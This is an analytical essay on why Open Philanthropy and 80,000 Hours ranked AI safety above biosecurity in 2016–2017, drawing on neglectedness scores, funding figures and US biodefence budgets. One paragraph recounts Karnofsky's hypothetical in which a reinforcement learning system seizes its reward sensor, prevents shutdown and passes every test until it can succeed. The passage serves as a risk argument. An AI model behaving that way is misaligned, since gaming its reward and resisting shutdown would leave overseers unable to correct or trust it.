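More than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme in 2016, but most were very small. At the end of that year, MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5. The main technical groups therefore had roughly a dozen people in total, not counting academics on grants or people working on strategy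 and policy.

Spending on AI safety remained far below spending on biosecurity, though the gap was closing. If federal spending on civilian biodefence had stayed at its 2012 level of $5.6 billion, it would have been 3,200 times global spending on AI safety in 2014 and about 850 times in 2016.

### A 10% chance within 20 years

Karnofsky set out the case for AI in two posts in May 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published on 6 May, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI would not have to match humans at everything. It could qualify by being able to do the jobs that account for more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people, or by being able to develop some other revolutionary technology without help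 from human scientists.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. The best of the surveys of AI researchers he had looked at gave a similar probability, but he thought most respondents had answered without much thought, and that people who agreed to answer might be unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

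He gave more weight to long discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three early-career AI researchers whom he described as close friends. With three others, they had listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list was not obviously long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent advances, had already proved useful for many tasks. In a leading image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Karnofsky thought a few more breakthroughs like deep learning might be enough.

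The inquiry could have reached a different conclusion, since Karnofsky said a longer and more varied list of problems could have given him a much lower probability. Outsiders had almost no way to check it because the researchers had not published their list. Karnofsky did not expect readers to share his view unless they formed similar relationships with experts.

The 20-year estimate mattered a great deal to the decision. Karnofsky wrote in the later post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that if he had thought the chance negligible, AI would still have been a focus area but would not have received such high priority. He considered a 20-year timeline urgent for a philanthropist because past philanthropy that built up organisations and research fields had often taken decades to pay off.

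He expected AI to do good on the whole, but saw a danger that authoritarians or terrorists would use it to gain enormous power, or that systems pursuing the wrong goals would cause catastrophic accidents. He tentatively thought such an accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions, but that the stakes could make even a low probability very important. In terms of expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability), he considered AI "something of an outlier in terms of importance".

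Karnofsky supported this by comparing AI with Open Philanthropy's work on US policy, where the largest wins it had discussed were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If work on AI had a 10% chance of being relevant within 20 years, the stakes had to be ten times as large to give the same expected value, and he thought they were larger still. Comparing AI with biosecurity would have been a harder test. Karnofsky wrote that most of the other potentially transformative developments he listed were not much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years, but he named pandemics as the major exception. AI stood out to him because its best and worst outcomes were so far apart, and because rapid progress in AI could speed up almost everything else on the list.

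### Little work on risk in a large field

Companies and universities were spending heavily on AI research, but very little of the money went to reducing the risks. Karnofsky found a few organisations that focused on risk, most of them with ties to effective altruism and some with substantial room for more funding. Few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning, and the leading researchers in that field had little professional incentive to think about distant dangers. Karnofsky wanted those researchers to take a leading part in work on the risks. He also wanted policy institutions to work out how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios.

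Musk's $10 million gift had cast doubt on whether the field was neglected. By May 2016 he was putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale who focused on AI risk. Governments had some interest but seemed heavily constrained, and individual donors gave less or supported other aspects of the problem. He concluded that the cause was "highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists".

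Musk's move to OpenAI could also have counted against that conclusion. The company's funders had committed $1 billion, and reducing risk was among its aims. The field would have looked well funded if the whole commitment were counted as AI safety spending. But 80,000 Hours recommends counting only direct effort, which at OpenAI meant the one or two people who worked mainly on safety. Karnofsky took this narrower view, and the staffing estimates for the end of 2016 support it. He thought the case for neglectedness was fairly strong but left "plenty of room for doubt", because well-funded laboratories and many researchers had expressed interest in reducing the risks. They might eventually pursue every useful line of work and make Open Philanthropy's efforts superfluous.

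### Why the work no longer looked futile

Karnofsky wrote that he had long seen AI as important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation was tractability. The argument was that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that even if it came within a few decades, the important methods might be so different by then that technical research done in 2016 would be irrelevant. He had previously given this argument considerable weight.

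He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, the argument is much weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, because today's methods are then more likely to resemble the ones that matter. Second, after talking to researchers about specific technical problems, he had come to believe that a substantial amount of work was worth doing, however long transformative AI took.

His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in whatever way earns it the most reward. DeepMind had trained such a system to play Atari video games, with the score as the reward. A more capable system operating in the real world might discover that it could set the sensor that reports its reward permanently to the maximum, then stop anyone from switching the system off or resetting the sensor. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set, but with disastrous results.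 The system might not behave this way until it had enough knowledge and freedom to succeed, so it could pass every test beforehand. Researchers could already begin designing systems that pursue a goal in the world instead of a signal that represents it.

Even if people can work on a problem, their work may not reduce the danger. Karnofsky's fallback argument was that funding AI risk projects would increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the problem, even if particular projects proved useless, and that those people might be ready when the danger was closer. He believed philanthropy was especially good at giving young fields this kind of steady support. This argument makes the case for AI harder to refute but also harder to test, since a grant could fail at its stated purpose and still count as having helped the field grow.

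He still saw "real questions" about how much useful work there was to do. He called the cause's tractability "reasonable", its importance "extremely high" and its neglectedness "high". He thought a reasonable chance of progress was enough for a cause that important and neglected.

### A bet of staff time

The larger bet mainly involved senior staff's time. Karnofsky was not sure his team would find any very large grants to make in 2016 and wanted to prepare for later years. Open Philanthropy then had plenty of money but too few people to decide how to spend it, so he normally preferred causes with "shovel-ready" opportunities that staff could fund quickly. He said he had hesitated over AI because it had few of these.

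A ranking by the good done per dollar can therefore differ from a ranking by the good done per hour of staff time. Suppose one staff member could find $10 million of good grants a year in an established field but only $2 million in a new one. Each dollar in the new field would have to do five times as much good to justify the same amount of work. A neglected field is likely to be at a disadvantage when ranked by staff time, because it has fewer organisations ready to receive money. In early 2015 the shortage of such organisations in AI safety had been a reason to wait, but Karnofsky now saw it as a reason to start, because he thought a year of preparation would lead to better grants later.

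He called this a risk worth taking rather than a prediction he was confident in. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for an occasional very large success. It planned to review its progress on AI in about a year.

Karnofsky also worried that he was working in an "echo chamber", in which his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his belief that the cause was important. Amodei and Steinhardt had advised on the 2015 report, helped produce the list of unsolved problems, contributed to the 20-year estimate and told Open Philanthropy which research seemed most useful. Any error in their judgement would have distorted his view of both the cause's importance and its tractability.

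Karnofsky's team had asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25. They met less strong scepticism than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. But most had spent little time thinking about the subject, and a few prominent people whom the team expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky said the conversations had made him slightly more positive about the cause, and they could justify little more than that.

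### Which judgement changed

According to his May account, the premise he had revised was tractability. In September 2016, he gave a longer history of his views in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which complicates that explanation.

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 from people connected with MIRI. He thought the subject deserved more attention than it was getting, but felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he assumed experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. By 2012 he thought the main counterargument was that advanced AI might work as a tool that gives people information, rather than as an agent that pursues its own goals.

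Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the risks or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore it or tear it apart, but it received much favourable attention, and he saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools and agents. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to people in the field. He had assumed that counterarguments existed, but reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference convinced him that they did not. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so there were no experts whose silence could count as evidence.

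By early 2015, Karnofsky had changed his explanation of the neglect. In 80,000 Hours' terms, he had believed that people neglected AI risk for a good reason and came to believe that they neglected it for a bad one. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), the summary he published alongside the longer document, describes this as a change in his view of the cause's importance. That fits poorly with his statement in May that he had long considered it important. Both accounts can be true if he had always thought the danger would be important if real, but doubted until about 2014 that it was.

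His view of neglectedness also changed. In early 2015, just as he accepted that the danger was real, he began to fear that the area was no longer neglected, because whatever had persuaded him might have persuaded other funders. During 2015 Open Philanthropy examined the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals and decided to help fund it. It then hired Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey the field. Karnofsky also changed his mind significantly that year about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

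| | Early 2015 | May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | High risk, on a level with biosecurity | Extremely high, an outlier |
| Neglectedness | Uncertain after Musk's gift | High, particularly among philanthropists |
| Tractability | Highly uncertain opportunities | Reasonable |

All three judgements became more favourable to AI. The shorter timeline affected two of them by making the danger more pressing and current research more likely to be relevant. On the third, neglectedness, Open Philanthropy stopped worrying that other funders were about to fill the field. This supports part of the common account, since Karnofsky's case would have been weaker if several more donors like Musk had appeared.

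A funder who looked only at how much money AI safety received, however, would have had less reason to enter in 2016 than in 2014. Actual spending grew from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015. If importance and tractability had stayed the same, that growth would have made an extra dollar 47% less valuable under logarithmic returns, or 27% less valuable under square-root returns, which may suit a young field better. The larger field may have offered better grants, which would offset some of this loss, but that is a gain in tractability.

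Biosecurity had not become less attractive either. Karnofsky did not use government spending on biosecurity as an argument for AI, and in September he still named biosecurity as an outstanding cause by all three criteria. AI had been far more neglected than biosecurity throughout, even when Open Philanthropy ranked AI lower. Neglectedness therefore explains why a reasonable chance of progress was enough to justify the bet, but not why Karnofsky made it in 2016 rather than two years earlier.

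Karnofsky concluded that he should recognise such causes faster. He resolved to demand less proof before concluding that an unusual idea lacked support because nobody had engaged with it, and to give more weight to ideas that had caught the effective altruism community's attention. This approach would have led him to AI sooner, but it also increases the risk of an echo chamber, because a funder who discounts outsiders' silence has fewer ways to discover a mistake. Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had influenced him, though he thought it a relatively minor factor.

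### How staff compared the causes in 2017

By 2017 Dewey was in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI. In a talk that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he said that neglectedness "still looks really high" (Dewey 2017). He had thought it quite possible that rising interest in AI would crowd the field, but few other funders had entered it. He rated tractability higher than before, because it had been easier than expected to interest AI researchers in the problems Open Philanthropy cared about.

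Dewey's optimism applied mainly to technical research. Universities already had professors and students with the right skills, and grants, workshops and fellowships could draw them in. He was much less sure how to build a field that studied what governments and companies should do about advanced AI, because no academic discipline seemed to have the right people. Both kinds of work were neglected, but Open Philanthropy only knew how to spend money on technical research. Dewey did not compare AI with biosecurity.

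His colleague Claire Zabel (2017) did make the comparison, in a talk on catastrophic biological risks. She focused on events that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people and threaten civilization's long-term future. Her best guess was that deliberate attacks were the greatest danger, followed by laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. GiveWell had ranked natural pandemics first in 2014, when it considered current threats of every size. Open Philanthropy ranked preventing the catastrophes Zabel described as a high priority, though she called that ranking somewhat uncertain.

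Zabel thought biological risks were less likely than AI to do lasting damage to the far future. She added that work on AI had more to gain, since AI that went well could greatly improve human life, whereas the best result in biosecurity was that nothing happened. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because preventing a pandemic that would end civilization also protects the benefits of AI and everything else people might achieve. AI has this advantage only if a funder can help bring about a good outcome as well as prevent a terrible one.

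The two causes also differed in whose cooperation they needed. A few laboratories had most of the advanced AI capabilities, while biotechnology might one day put great destructive power within reach of millions of people, which would make biological attacks harder to prevent at the source. But defenders can develop vaccines and treatments without the attackers' cooperation, and Zabel saw many projects on which a newcomer would probably make progress, often by gathering and analysing existing information. Her talk gives little reason to think that Open Philanthropy preferred AI because biosecurity was intractable.

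Zabel said biosecurity had lacked funding for a long time, many people had left the field, and young people were finding it very difficult to enter. The shortage also gave the remaining researchers a reason to concentrate on small outbreaks and attacks, which are more common than civilization-threatening ones and so looked more relevant to funders. Until very recently, she said, it had been almost taboo to discuss events that would kill more than a million people. In her account, AI ranked higher because its long-term risk was larger, but worst-case pandemics were also neglected.

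At a public event in May 2017, Karnofsky said that if he knew humanity would be wiped out within 100 years and had to guess how, he would probably guess a pandemic, according to a transcript published by GiveWell (2017). This informal remark about extinction does not contradict Zabel's broader judgement, because AI could also ruin the long-term future without killing everyone, for instance by giving one group permanent power over the rest. In the same talk, Karnofsky explained that some catastrophic risks had become focus areas because they were more neglected than climate change, and gave pandemics as his first example.

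## How 80,000 Hours turned the criteria into scores

Karnofsky looked for causes that stood out on one criterion, while 80,000 Hours combined all three into a score. By 2016 it had scored ten problems and ranked AI first, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Each criterion had its own score, so this method should show how much of AI's lead over biosecurity came from neglectedness.

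### How the points work

Problems differ so much in size and funding that 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale, like the Richter scale for earthquakes. Two points represent a factor of ten, so one point represents a factor of about 3.2. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so the sum of a problem's three scores represents the good that an extra person or dollar would do.

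The neglectedness score depends on how much money or how many people already go to the problem:

| Neglectedness score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

For budgets between the rows, the score is 22 − 2 × log₁₀(annual spending in dollars). If money and staff give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, since that is where most of the resources are. Its example mistakenly gives a 4 to a problem with 1,000 staff and $10 billion a year, a budget that scores 2 in the table. 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, so most problems can score no higher than 10.

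Solvability scores run from 0 to 8. A problem scores 8 if doubling the direct effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve 10%, 4 for 1%, 2 for 0.1% and 0 for 0.01%. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as being certain to solve a tenth of it.

Scale scores run from 0 to 16. A problem scores 16 if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10%, 14 for a cut of 1%, and 12 for 0.1%. A problem also scores 12 if solving it would save 100 million years of healthy life a year, and 80,000 Hours gives curing cancer as an example. It calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and very sensitive to people's values. Someone who gave preventing extinction a thousand times less weight than 80,000 Hours does would subtract 6 points from a problem whose score came from extinction risk. That could eliminate most of AI's lead over global health, but it would change the comparison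 between AI and biosecurity much less, since both score highly because of extinction risk.

Suppose that 100 people work on a problem (neglectedness 8), another 100 would solve 1% of it (solvability 4), and solving all of it would cut the risk of extinction by 10% (scale 16). The extra 100 people would cut the risk by 0.1%, or 0.001% each. The three scores add up to 28, and 80,000 Hours gives the same 0.001% figure for one extra person working on a problem with that total. It advises against relying on these absolute figures and uses the totals only to compare problems.

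### AI's lead over biosecurity

In the 2016 list, AI scored over 6 points higher than health in the developing world, which implied that it was more than a thousand times as promising. 80,000 Hours "recommended" three areas: AI, promoting effective altruism, and research into which problems deserve priority. It only "sometimes recommended" biosecurity and nuclear security.

The original table of scores is missing from 80,000 Hours' current profiles, and only fragments of it survive in later accounts. A forum reply to a reader called OmariZi, written on behalf of 80,000 Hours, put the scale of AI at 100 to 1,000 times that of factory farming, or 4 to 6 points higher, with similar ratings for neglectedness and solvability. Biosecurity scored 6 points higher than land use reform on scale but only 3 points higher overall, so it must have scored 3 points lower on neglectedness and solvability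 combined. These fragments are not enough to recompute the totals for AI, biosecurity and nuclear security.

The rubric can still supply neglectedness scores, because they depend only on spending. For AI safety, AI Impacts forecast spending of $10.5 million in 2017. For biosecurity, 80,000 Hours' best figure comes from *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, which Gregory Lewis, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic to replace its 2016 profile of the subject. Lewis put current spending in the billions of dollars a year, or about $1 billion after a rough adjustment for how well the money was directed. For nuclear security, the 2016 profile gave a range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

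| | Annual spending | Neglectedness score under the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $10.5 million | 8 |
| Biosecurity | About $1 billion | 4 |
| Nuclear security | $1–10 billion | 2–4 |

On these figures, AI scores 4 points higher than biosecurity on neglectedness, which represents a factor of 100. This gap may be too large because the figures come from different years. By the time Lewis was writing, AI safety received tens of millions of dollars a year, which would score between 6 and 8 and make the gap between 2 and 4 points.

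Solvability probably added little, since Lewis called progress on biological risks "moderately tractable", the same phrase 80,000 Hours used for AI. Scale is harder to judge. Lewis thought AI likely posed the greater overall risk, and that biosecurity should be a more junior part of a longtermist's portfolio, "but not massively more junior". Solving AI risk would have to be worth 100 times as much as solving biological risk for scale to contribute as much as a 4-point lead on neglectedness, and nothing in his comparison suggests a difference that large.

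Neglectedness therefore probably accounts for most of AI's lead over biosecurity in this system, which fits the common account better than Open Philanthropy's own reasoning does. But neglectedness can't explain why AI came first overall, because factory farming scored about the same as AI on neglectedness and solvability, and lower on scale.

### The 2017 changes

In February 2017, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced a revised method. Solvability, previously a qualitative rating, became the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. Neglectedness now counted only direct effort, because 80,000 Hours had tried to include resources that might help by accident and found this impractical.

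The second change makes fields with large public budgets look more neglected, because much of the money serves other purposes. 80,000 Hours expects a lower solvability score to compensate. Suppose a field receives $1 billion of direct effort and $9 billion of equally useful incidental work, and that doubling the whole $10 billion would solve 1% of the problem. Doubling only the direct effort would raise the total by a tenth and, with logarithmic returns, solve about 0.14% of the problem.

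| Method | Neglectedness | Solvability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all $10 billion | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Count the direct $1 billion and adjust solvability | 4 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Count the direct $1 billion but leave solvability unchanged | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the scorer makes the adjustment, the field's overall score stays almost the same, but if the scorer forgets, the field looks ten times as promising as it should. The small difference that remains after the adjustment arises because the first extra dollars do more than later ones. The direct-effort rule therefore moves the effect of public money from the spending figure, which anyone can check, to the solvability score, which outsiders mostly can't. Solvability usually rests on a judgement about the future, and 80,000 Hours considers it the hardest of the three factors to score.

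Lewis's $1 billion is a total weighted by usefulness, so it doesn't exactly follow either of the first two methods. The rubric allows this as long as the solvability score refers to a doubling of the same total. The result also depends on what counts as biosecurity. Lewis put planned US government spending for 2019 at around $3 billion, whereas *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a later 80,000 Hours profile, puts US biodefence spending that year at $17 billion, which changes the neglectedness score by 1.5 points.

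The neglectedness score for nuclear security depends on whose money the scorer counts. 80,000 Hours' current profile, *Nuclear weapons*, puts spending at about $1 billion a year after a quality adjustment, which scores 4, but philanthropic spending at only about $30 million, which scores 7. 80,000 Hours takes the low philanthropic total as a sign that there are neglected opportunities, though a scorer who used that total would also have to measure solvability against it.

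In 2014 Berger had counted the federal biodefence budget partly in biosecurity's favour. In the rubric, a large budget can only lower the neglectedness score, and any chance of influencing that budget has to be scored under solvability. When 80,000 Hours launched its first profiles of the two fields in April 2016, its *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016) warned that government interest in nuclear weapons made it harder for one more person to influence the outcome. *Why and how to use your career to work on biosecurity* (2016) listed promising ways to reduce the risk, such as regulating dangerous research, detecting outbreaks earlier and improving international emergency plans. Most of these depend on governments, so a newcomer's best opportunities may lie in the same public programmes that lower the field's neglectedness score.

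A reader of the 2017 announcement worried that the new definition of solvability would make poorly funded projects look intractable, but guessed correctly that their high neglectedness scores would make up for it. Suppose a drug will cost $1 billion to develop, and each dollar brings it closer by the same amount. If the project receives $10 million a year, doubling that sum pays for another 1% of the drug, so the project scores 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. If it receives $100 million, doubling pays for another 10%, and it scores 6 on both. The total is 12 either way, so neglectedness is no reason to prefer a project whose returns do not diminish. *Against neglectedness*, a later critique of the rubric, extends the point to causes where progress does little good until every necessary part is in place.

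### Close calls

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more effective to work on than another only if their total scores differ by at least 4 points. It treats a gap of 3 points or fewer as more of a close call, even though a 3-point gap nominally means that work on one problem does 32 times as much good as work on the other.

AI safety's lead on neglectedness is close to that threshold. If biosecurity spending stays at $1 billion a year and the other two factors are equal, the lead shrinks to 3 points once AI safety receives about $32 million a year. That is still far less than biosecurity receives, but by 80,000 Hours' own standard, the difference in neglectedness alone would no longer justify much confidence in choosing AI safety over biosecurity.

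Errors in the scores could also close the gap. According to *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation*, 80,000 Hours advised readers to take its example scores with "a big pinch of salt". It had last updated some of them in 2016, thought some could easily be wrong by a couple of points, and suspected they were too spread out. If one total is 2 points too high and another is 2 points too low, a 4-point gap disappears. The essay notes that, taken literally, this warning means factory farming could easily be as pressing as AI, and land use reform could be more pressing than biosecurity.

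Some of the scale scores may be outdated. The rubric's example of a 16-point problem is eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics, which it equates with a 10% cut in extinction risk. 80,000 Hours now puts the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01% over the next century and thinks the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe could be as high as 1%. Together these come to about 1%, which would score 14. The comparison is rough, because the scale score can also include harm to the future short of extinction, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its yardsticks are not fully up to date.

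Even if every score were accurate, 80,000 Hours would not believe the largest gaps between them, which imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others. It suspects that a very high score may reflect an unnoticed mistake, and that work on seemingly unimportant problems may prove useful in unexpected ways.

It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. The comparison between AI safety and biosecurity has the same weakness. AI safety is a small part of the work on AI, chosen because it aims to prevent catastrophe, while biosecurity budgets pay for defences against threats from anthrax to seasonal outbreaks. Comparing AI safety only with work on worst-case pandemics would match one narrow problem with another. Critics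 quoted in *Excerpts from "Doing EA Better" on x-risk methodology* argue that the framework is so sensitive to how people frame a problem that their unstated assumptions can decide the result.

The best choice for a particular person may differ from the ranking. 80,000 Hours suggests adding up to 4 points for personal fit: 0 for someone who could not be motivated to do the work or lacks the skills, 2 for a reasonable match, and 4 for a potential world leader in the field. For a potential leader in biosecurity who would be badly suited to AI, personal fit could therefore offset AI's whole 4-point lead on neglectedness. Lewis similarly recommended that people with skills particularly suited to biological risks explore that field before considering a move to AI.

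### From numbers to words

80,000 Hours later replaced the scores in its profiles with written summaries of each factor. The biosecurity wording below comes from Lewis's profile, and the rest comes from the summaries that OmariZi compared.

| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Very large | Somewhat neglected | Moderately tractable |
| Biosecurity | Very large | Somewhat neglected | Moderately tractable |
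| Nuclear security | Large | Not very neglected | Somewhat to moderately tractable |
| Factory farming | Large | Moderately neglected | Moderately tractable |

AI and biosecurity have identical verbal ratings, although the rubric puts them up to 4 points apart on neglectedness alone. The ratings therefore don't show the factor that most separated the two. Spending figures still appear beside some of the ratings, and a reader who knows the old table can convert those figures to scores.

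OmariZi noticed that 80,000 Hours ranked factory farming below nuclear security, even though its ratings were at least as good on all three factors. OmariZi suspected an additional judgement about long-term value that the summaries did not explain. The reply confirmed that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call. It also pointed to the numerical scores, in which AI's far greater scale came mainly from its potential to contribute to existential risk or have other very long-term effects. This satisfied OmariZi, but it explained only why AI ranked above factory farming, not why nuclear security did.

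Another reader asked how 80,000 Hours produced its rankings and whether it combined individual ratings. Arden Koehler, its website director, replied that there was no formula or vote. She surveyed staff and outside advisers, discussed the results with colleagues and made the final decision herself, so her views could have an outsized influence. 80,000 Hours does not publish the surveys. She thinks the best advisers know the field and share the organisation's values, but people who share its values tend to be keener to help.

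Koehler said 80,000 Hours had dropped the numbers because they gave a misleading impression of precision, and because the estimates behind them were not "actually driving our views". If so, even the complete table from 2016 would not fully explain why AI ranked above biosecurity. The reader suggested scoring the factors that did drive the ranking. Koehler was unsure this would be much better, since the results might still look more precise than they were. She also had only two research staff. But she said importance, neglectedness and tractability still substantially influenced the ranking.

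Koehler also relied heavily on the previous list, which she treated as a starting point and revised as evidence came in. She named Howie Lempel among the people whose views had shaped that list. He had led Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks when the organisation ranked biosecurity first. 80,000 Hours also names Coefficient Giving among the main sources of research and advice for its current list. Agreement between the two organisations about AI is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

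## What government programmes and the bioweapons treaty covered

Biosecurity's neglectedness score depends on how much existing spending counts as work on the problem. Longtermists care most about worst-case pandemics, and the US budget has no separate line for them. To estimate how neglected these pandemics are, a funder has to judge how much protection comes from government programmes set up for other reasons and from the treaty that bans biological weapons.

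### What the $5.6 billion paid for

Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, added up what nine federal departments and agencies spent on defending civilians against biological threats. Their total for 2012 was $5,559.6 million, which GiveWell rounded to $5.6 billion in its first report on biosecurity. The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for 71% of it. Sell and Watson counted any programme with significant biodefence goals, even if biodefence was not its main purpose.

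Programmes that focused entirely on deliberate biological threats to civilians received only $478.3 million. None of that money went to the health department:

| Programme devoted only to biodefence | Department | Spending in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Work with other countries on laboratory security, research and disease surveillance | Defense | $229.5 million |
| Advanced research on defence against biological warfare | Defense | $30.8 million |
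| BioWatch, for early detection of biological agents | Homeland Security | $111.8 million |
| Research on resilience to attack | Homeland Security | $30.5 million |
| Running a national biodefence laboratory | Homeland Security | $29.0 million |
| Research on detecting agents | Homeland Security | $27.1 million |
| Threat assessment | Homeland Security | $19.6 million |

Neither total measures spending on worst-case pandemics. The smaller one covers deliberate attacks of every size, so it includes money for detecting anthrax, which is not contagious, as well as money for defending against an engineered virus. It omits programmes for natural outbreaks. It also omits programmes that serve more than one purpose, even if they might be valuable in a catastrophe, such as the federal Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals cope with a sudden influx of patients from any cause. Even in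 the larger total, Sell and Watson excluded money meant only for pandemic flu, which GiveWell considered the greatest current biological threat.

The share going to dedicated programmes also varied from year to year. Project BioShield, a federal fund for medical defences against attack, received most of its money in a few large instalments. One of these, in 2009, raised dedicated spending to $2,783.2 million, or 34% of that year's total. From 2001 to 2014, counting the amount requested for 2014, dedicated programmes received $13.9 billion out of $78.8 billion, or 18%, about twice their share in 2012.

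### Two points on the scale

Under 80,000 Hours' rubric, the two totals for 2012 give these neglectedness scores:

All civilian biodefence: 22 − 2 × log₁₀(5,559,600,000) = 22 − 2 × 9.745 = 2.5

Dedicated programmes only: 22 − 2 × log₁₀(478,300,000) = 22 − 2 × 8.680 = 4.6

The difference is 2.1 points, so biosecurity looks almost 12 times as neglected on the narrower count. With the totals for 2001 to 2014, the difference falls to 1.5 points. The choice of column in a budget table can therefore shift a score by about half of the 4-point margin that 80,000 Hours wants for a confident comparison.

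AI safety looked more neglected than biosecurity on either count of biodefence spending. It received about $1.75 million in 2014, which gives it a score of 9.5 for neglectedness. That is 7.0 points higher than biosecurity's score on the broad count and 4.9 points higher than its score on the narrow one. The two fields would have scored the same only if about 0.03% of the federal biodefence budget had counted as relevant to worst-case pandemics.

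### The budget to 2022

Sell and Watson's research centre kept publishing annual totals after it moved from Pittsburgh to Johns Hopkins University, but it switched to a broader category called health security. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated the 2017 total at $12.9 billion. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) put the 2018 total at $14.24 billion. Congress later ordered the first government-wide count. For the resulting *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked agencies to estimate what share of each programme supported biodefence.

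| Fiscal year | What the total covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Civilian biodefence | $5.46 billion |
| 2012 | Civilian biodefence | $5.56 billion |
| 2014 (request) | Civilian biodefence | $6.69 billion |
| 2017 (estimate) | Health security | $12.9 billion |
| 2018 (estimate) | Health security | $14.24 billion |
| 2022 | Biodefence, as agencies reported it | $12.06 billion |
| 2023 (request) | Biodefence, as agencies reported it | $11.27 billion |

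Most of the apparent doubling in spending between 2014 and 2017 comes from the change of definition. Health security includes nuclear and chemical threats, which received about 23% of the 2017 money, and general disaster preparedness, which received more than half. Programmes against bioterrorism received about 13%, and those against pandemic flu and emerging diseases about 10%. Together these two received roughly $3 billion, close to Lewis's figure for US biosecurity spending in 2019. The 2022 total is not comparable with either earlier series. It also includes extra health services during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, but not the emergency money that Congress voted in 2020 and 2021.

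The series, compiled by Inglesby's colleagues, puts total federal biosecurity funding at $5.46 billion in 2008 and an estimated $5.86 billion in 2013. This casts doubt on Inglesby's statement to GiveWell in 2013 that the budgets of federal agencies working on biosecurity had roughly halved in five years. Some programmes had shrunk a great deal, however. The 2014 request would have left the Hospital Preparedness Program, which matters in a severe pandemic, with 46% less than it received in 2006.

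Very little of the money went to preventing outbreaks from starting. In the 2023 request, OMB listed $264 million for prevention and $5,861 million for preparedness. The prevention figure is 2.3% of the total, although the same document's summary gives 6%, and agencies left $2.9 billion uncategorised. Earlier, FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reported an arms control group's finding that 2% of federal biodefence money went to stopping other nations and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. After COVID-19, the Biden administration asked Congress for a further $88.2 billion over five years. According to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022), $1.8 billion of that, again about 2%, was for biosafety and biosecurity.

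The three categories are different, so the agreement between them is partly a coincidence. A low share for prevention may be reasonable, because a country can prepare for an attack without the attackers' cooperation. But it makes American biodefence spending a poor measure of how hard anyone is working to keep states and terrorists from making biological weapons.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

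The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous pathogens for medical and other peaceful purposes. Work on the same microbe in the same laboratory can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, which makes violations hard to prove.

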